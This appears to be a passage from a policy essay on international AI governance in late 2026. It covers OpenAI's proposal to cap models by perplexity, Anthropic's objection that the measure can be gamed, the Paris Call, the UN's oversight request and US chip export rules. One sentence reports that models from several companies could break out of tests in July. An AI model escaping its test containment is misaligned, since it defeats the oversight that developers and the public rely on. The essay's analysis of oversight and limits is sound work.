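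On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed terms the companies might agree on. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to set limits on superintelligence and require safeguards before each step up. They reason that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

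A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity measures the result of training rather than the computation used, so a limit on it would not need tightening each time somebody found a more efficient training method. A company could also measure perplexity during training and stop before crossing the limit.

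Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to cooperate, but objected to relying on perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous without exceeding the limit.

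Kaplan's objection is serious, but it does not defeat the proposal, because regulators could combine perplexity with tests of dangerous skills and a limit on the computation used for reinforcement learning. Each addition would, however, give companies more to dispute. A larger weakness is that the proposal binds only the companies that accept it. Yudkowsky's point about capped AIs applies here too, since one laboratory's compliance does not prevent another from ignoring the limit.

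### What governments offered

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

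Shared alerts would have been useful in July, when several companies were learning separately that their models could break out of tests. But the Paris Call barely begins the first of the five steps. Its promise to allow testing requires little because it applies only where appropriate. And because the two leading AI powers are absent, the companies that signed are exposed to competitors that did not.

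Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can bring the United States and China into the same negotiations, which the Paris Call did not do, but it cannot overrule either, since both can veto action in the Security Council. A year is also very short by the standards of arms control. Negotiators spent more than six years on the biological weapons protocol without reaching an agreement.

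### Enforcement without agreement

The strongest international enforcement in AI so far comes from one government, the United States, acting mostly for its own security. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies had avoided the restrictions by renting NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a licence is now needed for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

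The rule relies on features that make AI easier to monitor than germs. The chips come from a few suppliers, and the data centres are large and have known owners who want to keep buying chips. Enforcement still depends on those owners knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company could rent computing power through intermediaries or spread its work among many small providers.

Losing access to overseas computing could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Since Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, the rule may do more to delay the spread of powerful downloadable models than any safety law.

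The controls are a poor substitute for an agreement, however, because Chinese companies cannot gain access to chips by behaving safely. Under Belfield's plan, a country that accepted inspection would receive chips and could lose them if it cheated. The chips would be, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, a reward that the other side can take away. The United States is already withholding that reward, so it has less to threaten China with, and China has a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Once China could make enough good chips, it would gain little by accepting inspection in exchange for American ones. American officials could still trade access for inspections while American chips are clearly better, but on 3 December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.
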